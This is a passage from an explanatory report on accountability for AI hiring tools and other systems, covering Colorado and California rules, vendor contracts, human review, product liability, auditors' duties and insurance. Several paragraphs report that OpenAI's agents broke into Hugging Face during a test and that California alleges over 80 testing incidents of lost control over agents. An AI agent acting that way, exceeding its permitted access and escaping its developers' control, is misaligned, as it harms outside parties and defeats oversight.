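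The model developer may have no duties under this law. A company that makes a component counts as a developer if it designed or marketed the component for tools of this kind, but not if someone built it into one without its actual knowledge. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) proposed requiring "midstream developers", such as the hypothetical vendor, to obtain the legally required documentation for the components they use and pass it to their customers. This would address the accountability horizon directly. But if the model developer is outside the law, it has no such documentation to give the vendor.

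Under another draft rule, an employer would violate the law if it couldn't explain how a screening tool influenced a rejection. Employers would then have a strong reason not to buy a tool that the vendor won't explain, which would put pressure on vendors to explain their tools. Vendors could still withhold trade secrets, but they would have to cite a legal basis and provide enough other information to meet their duties.

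Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for enforcement in the first fiscal year, which covers less than half of one employee's time. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding, and asks that the final rules take effect at least 12 months after they are issued. The request is understandable, since businesses may see those rules only shortly before January, but applicants have already waited through the repeal of one law.

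### What the contracts should settle

Statutes leave many details to contracts. In the hiring example, the model developer has a contract with the vendor, and the vendor has another with the employer. The vendor can't reliably promise the employer more than the developer has promised the vendor. For example, it can't reliably promise a month's notice of a model change if the developer may replace the model without warning. The two contracts therefore need matching terms on at least four subjects.

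"Reasonable time" is too vague a deadline for notice of updates when an employer is in the middle of a hiring season, so the contract needs to set a fixed deadline and list which updates require notice.

The employer needs the right to send an auditor who can see the vendor's instructions, test results and change records. A model developer with thousands of customers will probably refuse to let each of them inspect it. The vendor could instead ask the developer for an independent report that covers the version it uses, and for answers to the auditor's written questions.

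The employer and the vendor need to keep their logs for the same period, because neither party's logs explain much without the other's. The employer has a record of whom it rejected, and the vendor has a record of which version and instructions produced the score. If an applicant rejected in January complains in September, the logs may already have been deleted, since the EU's minimum is six months. Three years, as in Colorado, is a more useful default, with limits on who may open the files.

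An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Colorado's law divides liability for unlawful discrimination between developer and deployer according to their relative fault, and voids contract terms that shift liability for one party's own discriminatory acts to the other. For this reason, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises reviewing AI vendor contracts immediately. Suppose a court awarded an applicant $200,000 and found the vendor 70% at fault. The vendor could not use an indemnity to make the employer pay the vendor's $140,000 share. The vendor would not be liable under this provision if the employer had used the screener in a way the vendor never intended or agreed to. Either company may still buy insurance.

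### What AI vendors' terms say

Existing contracts mostly protect the vendor. TermScout, a contract-analysis company, found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and only 17% gave a warranty that they complied with regulations, according to figures Stanford Law School's CodeX centre published in 2025. If the invented vendor capped its liability at a year's fee of $50,000, and a faulty update cost the employer $400,000, the employer would bear the other $350,000. Colorado's law does not mention liability caps, so courts may have to decide whether some of them have the same effect as a forbidden indemnity.

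Lilian Edwards and colleagues examined the terms of 13 generative AI services in early 2023 and found that providers typically gave customers the rights to what the systems produced, but also made them responsible if it infringed someone's copyright. Several large developers have since promised to defend business customers against copyright claims, but such a promise would not help an employer accused of discrimination.

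Neither set of figures is specific to hiring software, and large customers can often negotiate better terms. Cobbe and colleagues report that AI services generally use standard-form contracts, at least for smaller clients, and make few if any checks on who their customers are or what they intend to do. A small vendor may therefore have to accept whatever notice and access the model developer offers. This is the best argument for setting some duties by law, because small vendors have little chance of negotiating them.

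### When it is fair to hold the user responsible

Both laws rely on people to catch some of the screener's errors. Four conditions determine whether a recruiter can fairly be blamed for missing an error.

The recruiter must have the authority to overrule the score. If every override needs a manager's approval, or if recruiters who often disagree with the screener get worse appraisals, then in practice they lack that authority. They also need time. A recruiter who receives 300 applications in a 7.5-hour working day has 90 seconds for each. Reading them properly, at five minutes each, would take 25 hours.

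Recruiters also need to see the CV and the main reasons for the score, and to know which kinds of CV the screener handles badly. If the software hides everyone below the cut-off, nobody has reviewed those rejections, and it would be unreasonable to blame a recruiter for them. Recruiters need training in how to interpret scores and recognise errors, because people in experiments have often followed biased recommendations.

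Regulators in several places use parts of this test. Colorado defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone who has authority to change the decision, has training, considers the primary evidence, understands the output's limits and does not default to it. California's criteria, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, are that a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and can change the decision. The EU has similar requirements for the people who oversee a system. None of these rules sets a minimum time per case, although time is the condition an employer can most easily neglect while appearing to comply.

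The same test has different consequences in the two states. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, California's rules cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, so involving a person who passes the three-part test exempts the system. The hypothetical employer therefore has a reason to place a recruiter between the screener and the applicant, and a recruiter who is too busy to disagree with the score becomes a moral crumple zone. In Colorado, the employer keeps its duties even after adding a recruiter, as long as the score still materially influences the decision.

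Colorado's August draft would also protect the person who reviews a complaint. Whenever feasible, the reviewer should be neither the person who made the original decision nor someone who works under them. Managers could not steer or punish the reviewer, and no automated decision tool could assist. The employer would have 45 days to finish the review and would have to give reasons specific to the applicant's evidence. But some reviews could be narrow. In one of the draft's examples, a shop's software denies a customer a credit card, and the reviewer may stop after confirming that the software worked as intended. A job applicant with a career break would need to argue that the screening software considered the wrong factor, because checking that it worked as designed would only confirm the unfair result.

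If a recruiter has authority, time, information and training and still rejects people without opening their CVs, it is fair to hold them responsible. If any of these is missing, the manager who set the working conditions should answer for the error, although a recruiter who notices the problem should report it. An employer might claim to have met all four conditions after giving its staff a short online course. Planting wrong scores among test applications would check that claim. If most recruiters miss the same one, the fault probably lies in how the employer has organised the work.

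### Duties in the hiring example

The table applies these principles to the invented case. EU or Colorado law already requires many of the vendor's and employer's duties, but most of the model developer's duties would have to be set by contract. Applicants have no row because they should not have to find the screener's faults.

| Party | Before release | At an update | In daily use | After a complaint |
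|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Documents the model's limits and permitted uses | Announces the change and keeps the old version available for testing | Warns vendors of faults that affect many products | Answers the vendor's questions about the version used |
| Screening vendor | Tests for errors and bias, writes instructions and, in the EU, completes the conformity assessment | Notifies the employer and repeats the tests before switching | Monitors error rates and records versions and changes | Supplies the records behind the score and corrects the fault for every customer |
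| Employer | Checks that the screener suits its jobs, chooses the cut-off and trains recruiters | Approves or refuses the new version | Tells applicants about the screener, gives recruiters enough time and compares results between groups | Explains the decision, corrects wrong data, arranges an independent review and informs the vendor |
| Recruiters | Complete the training and ask about anything unclear | Learn what has changed | Read the CV before confirming a rejection, overrule wrong scores and report repeated errors | Explain their own decision and leave the review to someone else |

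## Who answers when harm occurs, and what auditors answer for

Dividing duties in advance prevents only some harm. When an AI system injures people or costs them money, a court may have to decide who pays and whether an earlier audit makes any difference.

### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The person who claims compensation generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused their loss. Companies do not have to prevent every accident. A well-known American test, from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, compares the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

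*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a company sells an app that uses AI to recommend insulin doses. Another round of testing would cost $50,000 and remove a 1% chance of errors that would cause $8 million of injuries. The expected loss is $80,000, which is more than the tests cost, so the company is negligent if it skips them. In practice, nobody knows the probability *P* precisely for a new AI system. Courts also consider published standards, what similar companies do and any warnings the defendant received.

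Under strict product liability, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that its maker was careless. If the insulin app had a dangerous fault that reasonable testing missed, a negligence claim would probably fail, but a strict liability claim could succeed.

An audit is therefore more useful to a company defending against a negligence claim than against a strict liability claim. A clean report can help show that the company took reasonable care. Under strict liability, it helps only as evidence that the product was safe.

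American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot she blamed for her teenage son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

### The EU's new product rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) classifies software as a product, whether customers install it or use it online, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products that go on the market or into service after that date. Older products stay under the previous directive, from 1985, unless someone substantially modifies them.

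A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, even if its instructions list every conceivable danger. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, even if the product learned it after the sale. This closes much of Matthias's "responsibility gap" for compensation, regardless of who deserves the blame.

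Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software within their control, including updates, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. Suppose the insulin app is safe at launch, but its vendor later switches to a new version of another company's model and the app starts to misread blood-sugar levels. The vendor is liable for the resulting injuries, and no contract can limit what an injured user recovers. If the model itself is defective, the user can claim the full amount from either company, and whichever pays can usually seek a share from the other.

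Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

Injured people still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the company holds the evidence. The directive allows a claimant with a plausible case to ask the court for relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose them, or if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, for example by lacking legally required logs.

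Some systems are so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even with the documents. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its role in the injury, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Claimants are likely to request past audit reports. A report that warned the vendor about the fault a year earlier would damage its defence, while thorough tests of the same version could help it.

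A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody, not just the company itself, could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Their right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

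### The gap for rejected applicants

None of this would help someone whom the invented screener wrongly rejected. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that is never used for work. Discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves create liability under the directive, though other laws may provide compensation.

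In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in national courts. The Commission gave discrimination by recruitment software as an example. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act mainly sets duties and fines, and does not give injured people a general right to compensation.

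*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how harm during testing has become part of the European debate. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development too. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the platform Hugging Face during a test. The product directive would not compensate Hugging Face, because it covers only natural persons and Hugging Face is a company. A developer can also defend itself by proving that it had not put the system on the market or into service.

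### Three cases, three kinds of defendant

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the company that deployed the chatbot had to pay for its error. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement discounts. The chatbot replied that he could claim the discount within 90 days of buying the ticket, although it linked to a page stating that the airline did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

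British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument in February 2024. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision on this small claim does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply to many deployers, because Moffatt did not have to find out who had built the chatbot or why it was wrong.

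*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a vendor can be liable for hiring discrimination. Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform. Employers rejected every application, often within minutes. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers.

American discrimination law mainly binds employers, employment agencies and their agents. An agent here is anyone who acts on another's behalf, not an AI agent. In July 2024 a federal court in California dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let Mobley argue that it was the employers' agent, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The court reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday part of the traditional work of choosing and rejecting applicants. That reasoning would not cover a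 company that only sold them a spreadsheet.

In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age discrimination claim, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over rules that unintentionally disadvantage older people, according to HR Dive. In June 2026, the court let disability claims proceed on the theory that the software may use employment gaps as a proxy for disability or illness, according to FMG Law. The hypothetical vendor could face the same claim over its rule against career breaks.

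These rulings decide only which claims Mobley may pursue. The court has not found that Workday's software discriminated. Even if Mobley wins, employers can still be liable for what their agents do.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the developer OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. Neither claim requires proof that a product injured a particular customer.

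California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its inquiry (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to its stronger safeguards and the independent reports it had published.

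Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each per defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the Illinois maximum for a single first violation. If it counted a violation for every customer OpenAI allegedly misled, the total could be enormous. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

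The complaint also shows how outside scrutiny can end up in court. It puts the number of agents in the attack at about 700, the figure METR's investigators published in August.

### How SB 813 changed

The claimants in all three cases rely on laws that do not specify how far an audit can serve as a defence. California's legislature considered that question in SB 813 and changed its answer twice.

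| Version | Effect of a certificate or audit in court | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct | Developers, deployers and users |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took due care unless other evidence contradicts this | Developers only |
| Law signed in September 2026 | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the claim | Nobody automatically |

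Under the first version of California's SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI systems. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) uses a hypothetical case to show what immunity could have meant. If a company noticed serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but put the cars on the road anyway, and one killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

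The presumption of care stayed in SB 813 until legislators rewrote the bill around a state commission on AI standards, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) set out changes to the bill, including the clause that became law. Legislators dropped the commission in August.

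The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also develop procedures for removing auditors that misrepresent their findings, have a conflict of interest or suffer a security lapse. Companies can choose whether to hire one, and failing to follow a standard under the law does not by itself make them liable.

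The audit clause applies to any action alleging that an AI system "caused harm", so, unlike the 2025 versions, it could cover the invented applicant's discrimination claim. But it applies only to audits that follow a standard "identified" under the law. BSA objected that the bill did not specify who identifies a standard or how a court would know which one applies. Until the agency clarifies this, the clause may have little effect.

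### Should an audit protect a company from lawsuits?

A safe harbour is a rule that protects companies from liability if they meet stated conditions. Supporters see it as a fair exchange because a developer that seeks certification pays for the audit, opens its files and accepts standards stricter than ordinary care, and gets legal certainty in return. The law firm Pillsbury argued that the 2025 version of SB 813 would encourage responsible innovation in this way.

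Fear of lawsuits can also keep useful products off the market. Suppose the insulin app would prevent 100 serious dosing errors a year and cause two. The two victims could sue the company for releasing the app, but the other 100 people couldn't sue it for withholding the app. American law already accepts a version of this argument for some medical devices. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal approval of a high-risk device bars many lawsuits over its design. But in that case a public regulator had reviewed the device, not a private firm competing for clients.

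The first objection to any safe harbour is that victims would bear the losses from other people's carelessness. The Senate committee added that immunity would give deployers a reason not to look for dangers in a certified system, since knowing about them could make later harm seem intentional. It also expected certifiers to compete by lowering their standards. The Gujarat experiment supports that fear, because factories there bought false reports even though the regulator did not trust them. A certificate that removed $10 million of expected claims would be worth much more than those reports, so deployers would have a stronger reason to seek a lenient certifier.

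Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent people who sue companies, pointed out that courts can already consider whether a defendant followed good standards, so a company that did has a strong defence without immunity. On this view, immunity matters most when the standards were poor or the company was careless despite its certificate, which is when victims most need to be able to sue.

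Under the enacted law, a judge or jury can give great weight to a thorough audit of the right version of a system and very little to a two-week check of an old one. Victims can still win if the auditor made a mistake. But companies cannot know in advance how much an audit will help them, so they have less reason to buy one. BSA expected the opposite, that the clause would push companies into buying audits. It asked legislators to bar the use of a missing audit as independent proof of negligence, but the final text does not do so.

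The enacted approach is the most sensible for now, because audits vary too much in quality for a single legal effect to suit them all. A limited safe harbour could make sense once a public body regularly rechecks auditors' work. For example, it might protect audited companies from punitive damages, which courts add to punish a defendant, without reducing victims' compensation.

### To whom an auditor owes a duty

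An auditor owes its client whatever the contract promises and, usually, reasonable care. Many other people may rely on the report, but courts have been reluctant to let them all sue if the audit was wrong.

The classic American case is *Ultramares v. Touche*, from 1931. Accountants certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent, and gave it 32 copies of their report to show to others. A lender that relied on the report lost its money. New York's highest court refused to let the lender sue for negligence, because one careless mistake could then expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The lender could still sue for fraud.

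Britain's House of Lords took a similar view in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). It held that a company's yearly audit exists to help shareholders as a group supervise the managers, and that the auditors owed no duty to an investor who used it to decide on a takeover. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court let third parties sue for negligent misrepresentation only if the auditor specifically intended to influence them with the report. Many other states extend the duty to a limited group if the auditor knows the client will show them the report.

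No settled law yet covers AI auditors. If courts apply these rules to them, the legal positions of the people in the hiring example would probably be as follows.

| Person | Could they sue the screener's auditor for carelessness? |
|---|---|
| Vendor that hired the auditor | Yes, subject to any limit in the contract |
| Employer that the report names as an intended user | Probably, if it relied on the report and lost money |
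| Another employer that finds the summary online | Probably not |
| Rejected applicant | Probably not, though the applicant may have claims against the employer and the vendor |

This makes a report's list of intended users legally important as well as informative. The employer should insist on being named in it.

The court in *Bily* limited auditors' duty partly because it expected lenders and investors to protect themselves by making their own enquiries or negotiating better terms. That reasoning fits AI poorly, because a job applicant or a patient who depends on an insulin app can do neither.

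Courts have been more willing to hold a checker liable when someone is physically hurt. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in shoes that carried a magazine's seal of approval. A California appeals court let her sue the publisher for endorsing the shoes carelessly, although she had paid it nothing. The court rejected her strict liability claim because the publisher had not made or sold the shoes.

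The closest European precedent concerns breast implants that the French company PIP secretly filled with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, had approved the company's quality system. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to test devices or make surprise inspections, but must take all necessary steps once evidence suggests that a device breaks the rules. The court left compensation to national law, and a Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. An AI auditor who certifies only a company's management system could similarly be at fault for ignoring signs that the product is dangerous.

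### When an auditor misses a defect

An auditor can miss a defect without being negligent, since a faulty screener can pass even a large random test by luck. An auditor who chose the cases properly and reported the uncertainty would have done nothing wrong. The legal question is whether a reasonably competent auditor would have found the fault. AI auditing has few accepted standards, so the parties would probably have to rely on expert witnesses to argue this.

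Suppose the auditor tested only typed CVs, although the contract also covered scanned ones, and the employer had to spend $400,000 redoing a season's hiring. The auditor's failure would be easier to prove, but the employer would still have to show that it relied on the report and that a proper test would have changed its decision. If the court held the auditor 20% responsible and the vendor 80%, the auditor's share would be $80,000. If the contract capped the auditor's liability at its $30,000 fee, that cap could reduce the auditor's share, provided it bound the employer.

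### When a report goes stale

An auditor whose report was correct on its date does not become negligent because the vendor later changes the screener. If the vendor keeps showing customers the report as though it covered the new version, the vendor is misleading them. The auditor's position is worse if it knows this and says nothing, particularly if its name or logo helps sell the product.

Continuous assurance changes what an auditor promises. Brundage and colleagues want "living assessments, not stale PDFs", but an auditor who publishes a live status page implies that somebody is keeping it up to date. If the page still shows a clean conclusion three weeks after an alarm, a customer who relied on it may have a good claim against the auditor. The auditor should state how often it checks, which changes it can detect and how quickly it will withdraw a conclusion. Stating these limits protects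 the auditor and helps customers know when they need to make their own checks.

### Protecting auditors who act in good faith

Outside auditors can also face legal threats from the companies they examine. Testing a website with fictitious applicants usually breaks its terms of use, and researchers once feared prosecution under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. Christian Sandvig, who helped start the literature on auditing software, and other researchers challenged the law. In 2020 a federal court ruled that breaking a website's terms in this way would not be a crime under the Act. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy against charging people for good-faith security research.

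Neither step stops a company from suing over a broken contract or closing the researcher's account. The policy also concerns security flaws, so it may not cover someone who tests a hiring tool for bias. An auditor the company has hired needs less protection because the contract gives permission, but the company could still threaten to sue over an unfavourable report.

Brundage and colleagues propose "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith auditing and safety research, provided that auditors follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a liability gap, where nobody has to pay for harm. The law could do both by protecting auditors from lawsuits by the companies they examine while still letting people sue over careless reports they relied on. For example, it could bar the invented vendor from suing a researcher who submits fictitious CVs, keeps all personal data secure and gives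 the vendor time to fix any security flaw before publishing. The researcher would still be liable to a paying client for fabricating the results.

### What insurers cover

Liability matters less to victims if the company can't pay, and many vendors would need insurance to cover a large claim. Ordinary policies often have no terms specific to AI, so coverage depends on the type of loss. In the hiring example, the employer's employment practices policy would normally cover discrimination claims by applicants. The vendor's professional liability policy might cover claims over faulty software but exclude discrimination. Policies generally do not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and many exclude government penalties.

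The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' requests for exclusions. They also want public bodies to require the frontier developers they buy from to carry explicit AI coverage. Two of the paper's contributors work for AIUC, which sells such insurance.

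Insurers are wary partly because one fault can affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a claim this year. If the risks are independent, it can expect about ten claims and will rarely see more than 20. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and a single fault would affect all of them, the average is still ten claims, but the insurer faces a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000, which could bankrupt it.

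Specialist insurers have begun to offer cover for AI. In 2025 Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's insurance market. The policy depends on an initial assessment of the customer's system, and it can pay if the system later performs worse than in that assessment and causes a loss. This gives the insurer a reason to measure performance carefully, because an inflated initial score would make later declines, and therefore claims, more likely.

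### Can premiums reward good audits?

Insurers have paid for safety testing before. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, began in 1894 with money from fire insurers who wanted to know which equipment caused fires. Those insurers had many fires to learn from, but AI insurers have few past claims and the systems they cover keep changing, so it is hard to tell which audits predict lower losses.

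Even when an audit reduces risk, the premium discount may not cover the audit's cost. Suppose the invented vendor has a 2% chance each year of a $1 million claim, for an expected cost of $20,000. If a $60,000 audit halves that chance, the insurer can afford to reduce the premium by only about $10,000. If the potential claim were $20 million, the saving would be $200,000, well above the cost of the audit. Discounts are therefore most likely to cover the cost of auditing widely used products that can cause large losses.

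The discount also depends on the company being liable. Under the 2025 version of SB 813, certification would have removed most of the risk of injury claims, so the insurer would have had little reason to check whether the system was safe. Under the enacted law, an insurer still has to pay if a certified system causes harm through negligence, so it has a reason to distinguish good audits from poor ones.

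Insurers can also make audits a condition of cover, for example by covering the screener only if an auditor retests it after each model update. That would give the vendor a stronger incentive than a small discount, but an applicant could go unpaid if the vendor skipped one test and went bankrupt. The employer should therefore ask to see the vendor's policy before signing the contract, and check whether the policy covers discrimination, what its limit is and which missed tests would void it.
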